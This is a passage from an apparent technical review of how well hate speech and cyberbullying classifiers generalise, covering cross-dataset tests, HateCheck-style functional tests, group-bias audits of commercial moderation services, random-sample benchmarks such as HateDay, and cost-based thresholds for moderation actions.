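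The classifiers trained on toxic Wikipedia comments and on news comments had the highest recall on other data sets. Larochelle and Khoury attribute this to the variety of the training posts. These two sets had the most kinds of abuse, but they were also the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. The Wikipedia classifier's result on the test set for personal attacks may also be too high, because that set overlaps with the comments used for training.

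High recall on a new data set can mean only that a classifier flags many posts. On Formspring, the classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments found 84% of the bullying, while the one trained on Formspring itself found 57%. But the Wikipedia classifier also wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless posts, compared with 3% for the Formspring classifier. The Formspring classifier had the highest F1, at 0.55, and the next best, trained on news comments, reached 0.43.

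Classifiers did not always perform well on a second data set, even when it came from the same platform or had a similar label. The classifiers trained on offensive tweets and on Stormfront posts were both trained to detect hate speech, yet each found less than a fifth of the positive posts in the other's test set. The data sets had few distinctive words in common, and words with similar neutral meanings were often associated with positive posts in one set and negative posts in another.

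Emmery et al. (2019) ran a comparable experiment in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, mostly with bullying data. They used a linear support vector machine whose only input was which words a post contained. They also made two grouped sets, one by joining Formspring posts in batches of five and the other by joining all the messages on each ASKfm profile. A group counted as positive if it contained at least one bullying message. The table gives the F1 score for the positive class.

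| Test set | Trained on the same set | Trained on ASKfm posts | Trained on toxic Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKfm posts | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Formspring posts | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Twitter, general | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| YouTube | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| MySpace, ten posts at a time | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Twitter, found by searching for "bully" | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Formspring, batches of five | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
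| ASKfm, whole profiles | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The ASKfm classifier's F1 averaged 0.35 on the other seven sets, but its scores varied widely. On Formspring, which is also a question-and-answer site, it did almost as well as the classifier trained on Formspring data. On YouTube and the general Twitter set, it did better than the classifiers trained on those sets. Its low scores on those two sets must therefore be partly due to the test data, which is hard for every classifier in the experiment.

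The worst results came from the MySpace set and from the tweets found by searching for "bully". Many of those tweets report bullying, so the ASKfm classifier was tested on a different task from the one it was trained for. A classifier trained on the MySpace set scored 0.94 on it, which is suspicious because no classifier trained on other data scored above 0.45 there. Leakage could produce this pattern, for example if parts of one conversation ended up in both the training and test sets.

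The classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments averaged 0.39 on the bullying sets, compared with 0.35 for the ASKfm classifier, the best of those trained on a single bullying set. Emmery et al. take this as evidence that the bullying sets mostly contain plain aggression. Most of this lead came from the grouped sets, which include the Formspring batches, where flagging everything would score 0.60 because 43% of the batches are positive. On the five ungrouped sets that were new to both classifiers, the ASKfm classifier averaged 0.34 and the Wikipedia one 0.33. These results still support Emmery et al.'s conclusion, because the Wikipedia classifier did about as well as the ASKfm one without training on any bullying labels.

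Both research teams also merged their training sets. Larochelle and Khoury got their best overall F1 this way, but the merged classifier's F1 on Formspring was 0.46, compared with 0.55 for the classifier trained on Formspring alone. News comments outnumbered Formspring posts by more than 150 to one in the merged data and may have dominated its training. Emmery et al. merged only bullying data, and F1 on Formspring rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.47. These scores don't show how a merged classifier would do on a new platform, because the merged classifiers had trained on part of every data set used to test them.

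Classifiers are harder to test on private messages because researchers rarely have any. Emmery et al. had a small set of Dutch messages from Skype, Facebook and other services, donated by teenagers who had been bullied. They trained a classifier only on role-play, in which 200 teenagers acted as bullies, victims and bystanders on a closed test network. It reached an F1 of 0.67 on the donated messages and 0.52 on real Dutch ASKfm posts, not far below the 0.60 of a classifier trained on ASKfm. The donated set includes pages devoted to hating one person, which may be easier to recognise than ordinary bullying.

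The classifiers in both experiments are old, but newer networks also lose accuracy on other data. In one experiment reviewed in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), BERT's macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when researchers tested it on a different set of hateful or offensive tweets. According to the review, researchers disagree about which data transfer best. Some credit a large share of abusive posts, while others credit a large share of explicit abuse and less biased sampling.

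### Has the classifier failed, or do the data sets disagree?

A classifier can score lower on a new data set because it makes real errors or because the new annotators used a different definition. Larochelle and Khoury's results on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, include both. The annotators of the Stormfront data counted a post as hateful only if it deliberately attacked a group, so they often labelled casual racial slurs "harmless". Classifiers trained on other data sets flagged such slurs, which lowered their precision, though a moderator on an ordinary platform might well agree with the flags. The classifiers also missed attacks that contain no slur, such as telling someone they had "African blood". The annotators labelled these posts hateful, and most moderators would agree, so these misses were real errors.

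An operator can estimate how much the definition of bullying affects a classifier's score by relabelling some of the posts where the classifier and the data set's labels disagree. The classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments had a precision of 0.21 on Formspring. If moderators reread a random sample of its false positives under their own platform's rules and judged 40% of them to be bullying, its precision under those rules would be 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.40, or about 0.53. The moderators should also reread some posts that the classifier did not flag, because relabelling false positives alone can only raise its score.

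The threshold is another possible cause. A classifier may still rank abusive posts above harmless ones on the new platform but give all of them lower scores. Its recall then drops sharply at the old threshold, and lowering the threshold recovers much of it. The area under the ROC curve helps to distinguish a poor threshold from a poor ranking because it measures only the ranking. On pairs of data sets with little shared vocabulary, Larochelle and Khoury found areas from 0.55 to 0.95. The classifier that scored 0.55 ranked posts almost at random, so changing its threshold can't fix it.

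In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) used Reddit comments that had all been labelled for hate speech under one scheme, so differing definitions could not affect the results. They first trained a transformer on the comments and grouped the ones it represented similarly. They then put whole groups into the test set, so that new classifiers trained without any comments of those types, and kept the share of hateful comments the same in the training and test sets.

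When Züfle and colleagues split the data randomly, four transformers had an F1 of about 0.82 for hateful comments. On the hardest version of their new split, most scores were between 0 and 0.25, below the 0.38 that flagging every comment would have given. The platform, labelling guide and class balance were the same in both tests. They looked for a simple property that would explain which comments were hard, but found none.

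Their method searches for gaps in what a classifier has learned, so the scores approximate a worst case. A real platform is unlikely to send a classifier only posts of a kind it has never seen. However, a classifier with an average score of 0.82 can still fail almost completely on a particular type of post, and a moderator may not be able to guess which type.

### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short cases written to check one ability, such as recognising negation. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 such tests for hate speech in English, with 3,728 cases in total. They chose which abilities to test based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems take down posts that quote abuse to condemn it.

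Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "No immigrant deserves to die". A classifier will wrongly flag this sentence if it reacts to "immigrant" and "die" but ignores "no".

Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT and two commercial systems, Perspective API and SiftNinja. Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores text for toxicity. SiftNinja was a filter sold by Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

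| Test | Should the system flag it as hate? | The two BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat to a member of a group | Yes | 87, 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Insult by implication, such as saying a group belongs in a zoo | Yes | 71, 61 | 85 | 0 |
| Hateful statement made harmless by negation | No | 13, 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | No | 27, 33 | 16 | 80 |
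| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | No | 40, 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Swearing that attacks nobody | No | 99, 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Abuse of an individual, such as "You make me sick" | No | 28, 55 | 85 | 100 |

Perspective recognised every direct threat, with or without swearing, but flagged 96% of the harmless negated sentences. Swearing alone was not a problem for it. The direct threats in HateCheck use common verbs such as "shoot", which are likely to appear in any classifier's training data. Emmery et al.'s merged classifier missed a less familiar threat, "i will skull drag you across campus". According to Yin and Zubiaga, respelled insults and coded words are another common cause of missed abuse.

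#### Why passing shows less than failing

When a classifier fails one of these tests, for example by flagging "No immigrant deserves to die", the error is hard to attribute to an ambiguous post or a careless annotator. The sentences average about nine words, and the five people who checked each one almost always agreed on the label.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. SiftNinja got 96% of the negated sentences right, but only because it flagged almost nothing, and it missed 95% of the direct threats. Each test should therefore be paired with one whose correct answer is the opposite. The number of cases can also mislead, because most come from templates into which the researchers inserted the names of seven groups, so 140 cases may be only 20 different sentences. If those 20 were a random sample of all such sentences, a classifier that passed every one could still plausibly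 fail 14% of the others.

The clearest example of a misleadingly good score is in *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023). *HateModerate* found that OpenAI's moderation service got only 1.1% of the HateCheck cases wrong, but it missed 75% of the hateful tweets in hatEval, a set of real tweets about immigrants and women. It missed 95% in a third set, though unlike hatEval, that set contained tweets about political opponents, whom a hate speech rule may not protect.

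A current LLM may also have trained on the answers, since Röttger and colleagues published their cases together with the labels. A team that wants to test such a model should write new sentences of the same types.

#### Tests written from a platform's rules

HateCheck organises its cases mostly by sentence form. Zheng and colleagues instead started from the 41 hate speech rules that Facebook had in November 2022 and collected at least 100 examples for each rule, 7,704 in total. Most came from existing data sets, and GPT-3 wrote many of the rest. For the harmless examples, they looked for sentences that closely resembled the hateful ones.

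Facebook sorted the rules into tiers by severity. Four classifiers missed an average of 34% of the examples for the most severe rules, such as those against comparing people to animals, and 59% for the third tier. OpenAI's service did best, but it missed 22% of the examples for the most severe rules and 50% for the third tier. Most of the classifiers missed "MAKE WOMEN PROPERTY AGAIN!!!!", which contains no insult or swear word but breaks a rule against describing people as objects.

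Raising Perspective's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of the most severe examples it missed from 35% to 62%, and reduced the share of harmless examples it wrongly flagged from 65% to 43%. Both false positive rates would probably be lower on a live platform, where fewer harmless posts resemble hate.

The researchers then added half of their HateModerate examples to the training data of a RoBERTa classifier. Its failure rate fell from 42% to 28% on the remaining examples, and from 37% to 20% on HateCheck. The failure rate hardly changed on the classifier's three original test sets, so a team that used only those sets would have missed the improvement. Some of the gain on HateCheck may come from overlap, since HateModerate reuses 457 HateCheck cases.

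#### What a bullying test would need

Neither suite tests for bullying, and the labels in one HateCheck test are wrong for detecting it. That test labels messages such as "You make me sick" and "I will hurt you" as not hateful because they don't attack a protected group, so a system gets a perfect score only if it flags none of them. Perspective flagged only 15% of them, though its separate scores for insults and threats might have caught more.

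HateCheck also leaves out humour, because the people interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful. It leaves out anything that depends on the conversation as well. Both matter a great deal in bullying. An operator could write pairs of test cases that put the same message in different threads. For example, "nobody wants you here" could follow a friendly chat in one case and three weeks of similar comments in the other. Such pairs would test whether an LLM that receives the thread uses it.

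### Error rates for different groups

A classifier's overall false positive rate can hide a very high rate for a small group. Suppose one group writes 5% of a platform's harmless posts. If the classifier wrongly flags 40% of that group's harmless posts and 5% of everyone else's, its overall false positive rate is only 6.75%.

Around 2019, researchers found this kind of problem with African American English, the dialect of many Black Americans. Sap and colleagues found that its features were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of the English typically written by white Americans. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. A bullying detector with this flaw would probably flag teenagers who were only joking with friends in their own dialect.

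#### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries in English. They used four data sets, in each of which half the texts were hateful or toxic and half were harmless. One set consists of news comments from the same source as those in Larochelle and Khoury's experiment. HateXplain consists of short, mostly explicit posts. SBIC and ToxiGen contain many implicit attacks, and most of ToxiGen was generated by software. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful or toxic texts missed.

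| Service | News comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8%, 8% | 44%, 20% | 13%, 25% | 7%, 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58%, 2% | 77%, 4% | 50%, 22% | 39%, 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20%, 28% | 61%, 10% | 32%, 42% | 16%, 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17%, 26% | 41%, 9% | 9%, 53% | 6%, 33% |
| Perspective API | 3%, 21% | 42%, 21% | 22%, 55% | 1%, 75% |

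The 33% figure for OpenAI on ToxiGen may be a mistake. The paper also gives an accuracy of 70.3%, which on a balanced set would mean the service missed about 54%.

No service did well on every data set. Perspective may have done well on news comments partly because its developer, Jigsaw, published that data set. On ToxiGen it missed three quarters of the attacks, but the area under its ROC curve was still 0.83. It scored many attacks higher than harmless sentences but still below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have found more of them.

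ToxiGen had 200 toxic and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. For other groups, particularly disabled, Asian and Latin American people, the more serious problem was missed hate speech.

Such gaps do not always mean that a classifier is biased, because the sentences about one group may be harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also tested sentences in which they changed only the word for the group. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 compared with the word for the corresponding majority, a large change on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latin American people usually lowered it slightly. The training data may explain the effect of "gay", since 85% of the sentences in HateXplain that contained one of the neutral group words in this test were labelled as hate speech.

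In bullying detection, false alarms and missed abuse both do harm. A classifier could flag a pupil's post saying "I'm gay" and miss posts from classmates who mock him without using the word. The audit can't show how often either happens, because its data come from adults' comments, forum posts and generated sentences, none of it labelled for bullying.

#### Dialects and languages since then

The audit provides less evidence about dialect. Hartmann and colleagues read 928 wrongly flagged texts and attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's errors to dialect. That share would be small even for a badly biased service if few of the texts were in dialect, so it doesn't show how often a service wrongly flags harmless posts written in dialect. To measure that rate, an operator needs a sample of such posts, labelled by people who know the dialect well.

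The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 harmless posts per group, a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 8% could easily be due to chance. A gap as wide as the one for Google's service would be detectable with far fewer posts.

Hartmann and colleagues tested only English, and they note that studies of other languages, including Hindi and Arabic, often find worse performance. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides functional tests in ten languages, which took more than translating the English cases. It drops the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and it reworks the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. A platform that operates in several languages needs native speakers to write its test cases, even if a single LLM does the flagging.

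Many researchers still don't report results by group. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 hate speech studies published between 2017 and 2025. More than half used transformers or LLMs. Only 35.7% of the 56 studies fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate speech. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness.

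### Perspective API closes at the end of 2026

Perspective was still available in early December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Perspective's closure affects a large body of research. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. In 83 of them, researchers mainly evaluated Perspective, often as a baseline for a new classifier. Others used its scores to measure abuse, so any group bias in the scores could affect their findings.

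Even before the closure, results from different years were hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. The 2026 review reports that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A new classifier that outperformed Perspective's published score might therefore have performed worse than the version running on the day of the test.

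The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which the published documentation did not mention. Jigsaw also calibrated the scores on a data set in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance that a post on a real platform was toxic.

Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. After the shutdown, researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but they can't test Perspective on any others.

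## Testing on random samples of platform posts

Most of the tests described so far use posts selected by searching for insults or filtering with another classifier, or sentences written for the test. A random sample of everything posted on a platform avoids that selection, so hate or bullying appears in it at its real prevalence, among the same mixture of small talk, swearing and quarrels that a live classifier has to judge. Outsiders can't see the stream of posts that reaches a platform's own systems, so a random sample is the closest public stand-in for it.

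A random sample also contains abuse that a keyword search would miss. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) labelled 30,000 random tweets by users in Nigeria. They had used a list of hateful words and community names to find some of their training tweets. About 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the words on that list.

Random samples require a lot of labeling because cyberbullying is rare. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a team needs roughly 250 cyberbullying posts. It would have to label about 35,000 random posts to find that many at a prevalence of 0.7%, and about 250,000 at 0.1%. Usually three people read each post.

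### HateDay

*HateDay*, by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, is the best-known test of this kind. They started with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, each captured about ten minutes after posting. After removing retweets, they drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets each. Eight samples each cover one language, including English, Arabic and Indonesian. The other four each cover a country where most tweets are in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States.

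Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. The researchers counted attacks on people for their political affiliation as hate speech. Offensive tweets contain insults, threats or swearing but don't target a group of this kind. On average 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India, so the team collected about 430 labels for every hateful tweet it found.

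The researchers then tested Perspective API, the most popular open classifiers for each language, and two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Mean average precision across models and samples was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic data sets and 87.2% on HateCheck's functional tests. None of the best classifiers had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold. The highest F1 was 0.47, on the Indian tweets.

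#### Which tweets caused the errors

Much of the lost precision came from offensive tweets that attacked no group. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, and in five of the twelve samples they outnumbered the hateful tweets among those 50. Offensive tweets share much of their vocabulary with hate speech and are from 2.5 times as common (in French) to 19 times as common (in Portuguese).

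Some neutral tweets also scored highly. Several quoted hate speech, such as one asking which political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation.

In ten of the twelve samples, attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. Such attacks are much rarer in academic data sets than they were on Twitter. Average precision was higher when the targets in a language's or country's academic data more closely matched those in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant effect. However, the correlation rests on only twelve samples, and the prevalence of hate varied among them. Higher prevalence raises average precision by itself, and India had the highest prevalence and the highest average precision.

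### How much of the gap is due to prevalence

The researchers conclude that academic tests greatly overestimate how well classifiers detect hate on a real platform. But a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts in the test set, so each score has to be compared with the chance level for its own test set.

The chance level on HateCheck is very high. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 421 HateCheck sentence templates that appear in the same form for all seven target groups, 325 of which (77%) are hateful. The hateful share of the full suite is somewhat lower because the tests for harmless swearing and for abuse of individuals contain no hate. *NAIJAHATE* reports a hateful share of about 31% for English academic data sets.

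| Test posts | Mean, all models and samples | Perspective, English | Llama 3.1, English | Chance level, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 87.2% | 95.1% | 88.5% | Up to about 77% |
| Academic data sets | 40% | 58.9% | 38.8% | About 31% |
| Random tweets | 9.4% | 10.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |

One open English classifier scored 65.9% on HateCheck, which is probably no better than chance. Given that, a mean of 87.2% is not especially impressive, and 9.4% is far better than it looks.

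Dividing each score by its chance level would instead unfairly favor the random tweets. Perspective scored about 25 times the chance level on random English tweets and only 1.9 times on the academic sets, but even a perfect classifier can't exceed 3.2 times the chance level when 31% of posts are hateful.

A fairer comparison is with the average precision that the same classifier would have if only the prevalence of hateful posts changed. One can estimate this by assuming that the classifier's scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres one standard deviation apart. If 31% of posts are hateful, the average precision is about 59%, which matches Perspective's result on the English academic sets. If only 0.4% are hateful, it falls to about 2%. Perspective's average precision on the random tweets was 10.1%, with a 95% interval of 6.6% to 13.6%.

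The Nigerian results show the same pattern. The researchers' own classifier, trained on Nigerian tweets, had an average precision of 83% on held-out tweets from its training collection, about 28% of which were hateful. On the random sample, where 0.16% of tweets were hateful, its average precision was 34%, whereas the calculation with two bell curves predicts about 8%.

In both cases, the score fell less than it would have from the change in prevalence alone. The most likely reason is that ordinary harmless tweets are easier to classify than the keyword-search results in many academic data sets.

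The predictions are rough because average precision at such low prevalence depends heavily on the few highest-scoring posts, where real scores may not follow a bell curve. The Nigerian results also allow a check that doesn't assume a bell curve. The highest-scoring 1% of random tweets included 60% of the hateful ones, and about 10% of the tweets in that group were hateful, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.9%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 96% on a benchmark where 28% of posts are hateful.

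If an operator deleted everything the classifier flags, nine out of ten deletions would still be wrong, so the warning against automatic deletion holds. But the drop in average precision does not show that classifiers get worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones when used on a real platform.

#### Where classifiers did lose skill

Comparing two classifiers on the same random tweets removes the effect of different prevalences. In the Nigerian study, XLM-T, a transformer built for tweets in many languages, had an average precision of 22.5% after training on Nigerian tweets and 0.6% after training on HateXplain, a data set of American posts. The version trained on HateXplain gave very high scores to a common Hausa greeting because one of the words looks like an antisemitic slur in American English.

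*HateDay* reports a similar case. An open Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on academic data and 3.5% on random tweets. Even if half of the academic posts were hateful, the lower prevalence of hate in the random tweets would alone have reduced its score only to about 9%. The classifier may have been trained on some of the academic posts used to test it. Perspective scored lower on the academic data (65.5%) but higher on the random tweets (11.1%). Someone who chose an Indonesian classifier by its academic score would probably have picked the one that did worse on random tweets.

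These comparisons are uncertain because the samples contain so few hateful tweets. The paper's counts range from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, although 430 would be 2.2% of the Indian sample, not the reported 1.7%. Perspective's score for Kenya, 9.1%, has an interval from 3% to 15%. The Nigerian random sample contains just 49 hateful tweets. All the *HateDay* tweets also come from one platform on one day, so different news could have changed the amount of hate and its targets.

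### How much people would have to read

If a platform uses the classifier to choose posts for human review, what matters is how much of the hate reviewers find for a given amount of reading. The researchers estimated this for the best classifier on each sample:

| Share of tweets that reviewers read | Hate found, most HateDay samples | Hate found, Nigerian study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20–40% | 60% |
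| 10% | 70–90% | 76% |

Reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones in the *HateDay* samples. In Turkish, reading 10% of tweets would uncover only 40% of the hateful ones.

Reviewers find hateful tweets at a much higher rate in the top 1% of tweets than in the rest. At a prevalence of 0.7%, if the top 1% contains 30% of the hate, reviewers see about 21 hateful tweets per hundred. If reading the next 9% brings the total found to 80%, they see about four per hundred in those additional tweets. In the Nigerian study, the rate drops from about 10 per hundred to about 0.3 per hundred.

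Whether people can read a random sample depends on the size of the platform. One percent of Nigerian tweets was about 9,200 a day in 2023, which a small team could read. Ten percent of English tweets was 5.1 million a day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that moderators on large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day. At 800 a day, reading 5.1 million tweets once would take about 6,400 people working each day.

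That 2026 study, by many of the same researchers, examines a cheaper approach, in which reviewers start with tweets that are likely to be hateful and already popular. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had received no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting, and the most popular 11% had received 80% of the engagement. In a simulation covering all eight languages, showing reviewers 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost about 16.6% of Twitter's annual revenue, while preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would have cost 7.9%.

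The simulation overstates both the labour required and the reviewers' accuracy, because it assumes that three people read every tweet and that they catch every hateful tweet they read. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much harm reviewers prevent. On a real platform, reviewers would have to predict which tweets will become popular, so the saving would probably be smaller.

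Platforms also have information that these researchers lacked, including an account's history and connections, the rest of the conversation, users' reports and the platforms' own labelled data. Any of these could reduce the amount moderators have to read, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

### A stricter definition and a newer LLM

For the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues enlarged the collection to 540,000 tweets from the same day and labelled them under Twitter's hateful conduct policy, which doesn't protect political groups. Average prevalence across the eight languages was 0.29%, less than half the earlier figure. In German it was 0.25% instead of 1.0%, largely because two thirds of the German hate in *HateDay* had been political. Measured prevalence therefore depends on the rules as well as on what people post, so an operator should label a random sample under the platform's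 own rules before using the prevalence formula.

The average precision of the best classifier for each language ranged from 2% for Turkish to 31% for French. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, and a reviewer who read only that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22.

The LLM results in the earlier studies are weak evidence about how current LLMs would perform. Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 had only 8 billion parameters each. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of yes answers as the tweet's score. This score has only four possible values, so thousands of tweets were tied, and average precision penalises a model that can't rank them. GPT-3.5, the LLM in the Nigerian study, scored 3.1%.

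The 2026 study added GPT-5.1, a much stronger LLM from OpenAI. Like the older classifiers, it reached high recall only at very low precision. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it defined hate to include subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, whereas the annotators' definition covered direct attacks and incitement to violence. The model also received only the text of each tweet and returned a single yes or no, so the researchers could not test how well it would rank tweets for review.

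Newer LLMs may do better, but published tests on random samples have not kept up with them. For example, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* covers four recent LLMs, but its hate speech test uses sentences from HateCheck rather than a random sample of posts. To find out how a current LLM performs on ordinary posts, an operator will have to test it on a random sample from their own platform.

### What carries over to bullying

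Prevalence affects bullying detection just as it affects hate speech detection. The problem with offensive posts, which were ten times as common as hateful ones in the Nigerian sample, probably applies to bullying too.

These samples can't show how well a classifier would separate bullying from other offensive posts, because their labels don't record whether an insult was one of many or whether the author knew the target. Bullying without offensive words would also be among the tweets labelled neutral. Nobody can therefore work out how common bullying is from the share of offensive tweets.

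Ranking posts by popularity would also be a poor way to find bullying. A cruel comment that only the victim and a few classmates see gets almost no engagement, so it would end up near the bottom of the review queue.

#### Are there random samples labelled for bullying?

Bullying data sets are rarely random samples. For the Instagram set described in *Prediction of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network*, Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues (2015) collected about 3.2 million posts with their comments from public profiles. They kept only the 697,000 posts where someone other than the owner had used a profane word, which removed 78% of the posts before anyone had checked them for bullying. They then applied a minimum of 15 comments. The set's 29% bullying rate is therefore the rate among long, profane threads.

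Van Hee and colleagues' ASKfm posts are the closest thing to a large random sample. Of the English posts, 4.7% were labelled as cyberbullying. Their classifier had a precision of 73% and a recall of 57%, according to a table in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, which implies a false positive rate of about 1%. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be 28% at a prevalence of 0.7% and 5% at 0.1%. Because the labels were based on a loose definition of cyberbullying, the result is little evidence of how well the classifier detects repeated attacks or unequal power.

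The only random sample with separate labels for repetition and power seems to be Ziems and colleagues' set of 222 tweets, and it includes only tweets that mention another user. Six of the tweets were labeled as bullying, three showed harmful intent, and two met the criterion for repetition. The researchers used the sample to estimate how common each criterion is. They did not test a classifier on it, and it would be too small to do so reliably. If a classifier found five of the six bullying tweets, its true recall could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

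A larger sample of this kind would not be very expensive. If 2.7% of tweets that mention another user are bullying, as among those 222, a team would need to label about 9,300 to find 250 cases. At the 36 cents per tweet that Ziems and colleagues paid, that would cost about $3,300. If the share is 1%, it would cost $9,000. Getting reliable labels would be harder. On the random tweets, kappa was only 0.25 for bullying and 0.04 for repetition, even though the annotators could see the thread.

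## Setting a threshold and measuring a live system

A random sample of posts shows how well a classifier ranks them. To use the ranking, an operator has to choose the scores at which to delete a post, send it to a reviewer or ask its author to reconsider. The operator then has to measure how many of those decisions are right on live posts and whether they leave anyone better off.

### From a score to an action

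Suppose for now that the score is a true probability, so that 30% of the posts with a score of 0.30 are bullying. Let C_fp be the cost of acting on a harmless post and C_fn the cost of failing to act on a bullying post. For a post that has probability p of being bullying, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to

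p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The usual reference for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how an operator weighs the two kinds of error. An operator who deletes everything above 0.90 is implicitly treating a wrong deletion as nine times as bad as a missed case of bullying.

Each action can do different harms, so each needs its own threshold. The table uses invented weights for these harms, where 1 is the burden of one reviewer reading one post. Leaving a bullying post up counts as 50, deleting a harmless one as 20, and annoying an author with a needless prompt to reconsider as 0.5. In this example, a prompt prevents a tenth of the harm from bullying posts, because most authors post anyway.

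| Action | Cost if the post is harmless | Harm avoided if it is bullying | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a reviewer | 1 | 49 | 0.02 |
| Prompt the author before posting | 0.5 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Delete, with no reviewers available | 20 | 50 | 0.29 |
| Delete at once instead of sending to a reviewer | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |

The last two rows describe the same deletion, but the alternative to it differs. Without reviewers, the alternative is to leave the post up, so it makes sense to delete even some posts that are probably harmless. If reviewers are available, one of them can read the post and decide correctly, so only near-certain cases are worth deleting unread.

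The 0.95 threshold assumes instant review. If a post does 10 units of harm while waiting in the queue, deleting it at once saves 11 units instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 0.63. A platform that cuts its review staff and lets the queue grow therefore has a reason to delete more posts automatically, even though its classifier has not improved.

The threshold should also depend on severity. If missing a threat is 500 times as bad as having a reviewer read one post, a 0.2% chance of a threat is enough to justify a reading, so a system that can tell threats from insults should use a lower threshold for threats. Few platforms have enough reviewers to read every post the rule would send them. When reviewers can't read them all, they start with the posts where a reading is expected to prevent the most harm and stop when their time runs out.

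The rule applies to each post separately, and operators can make mistakes by applying it to an average. Suppose a system deletes 1,000 posts, of which 800 have a 99% chance of being bullying and 200 have a 54% chance. Precision is 90%, which seems consistent with a threshold of 0.90, but under that threshold the system should not have deleted any of the 200 posts with a 54% chance.

### Correcting the score for real prevalence

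A score is calibrated if it matches the observed share of bullying. To check calibration, an operator groups posts by score, labels some from each group, and compares the share of bullying with the average score. A classifier trained on a balanced set will fail this check on a live platform, because half the posts it learned from were bullying. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker explain in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that a classifier's probabilities are not valid for real data when the class shares differ from those in training.

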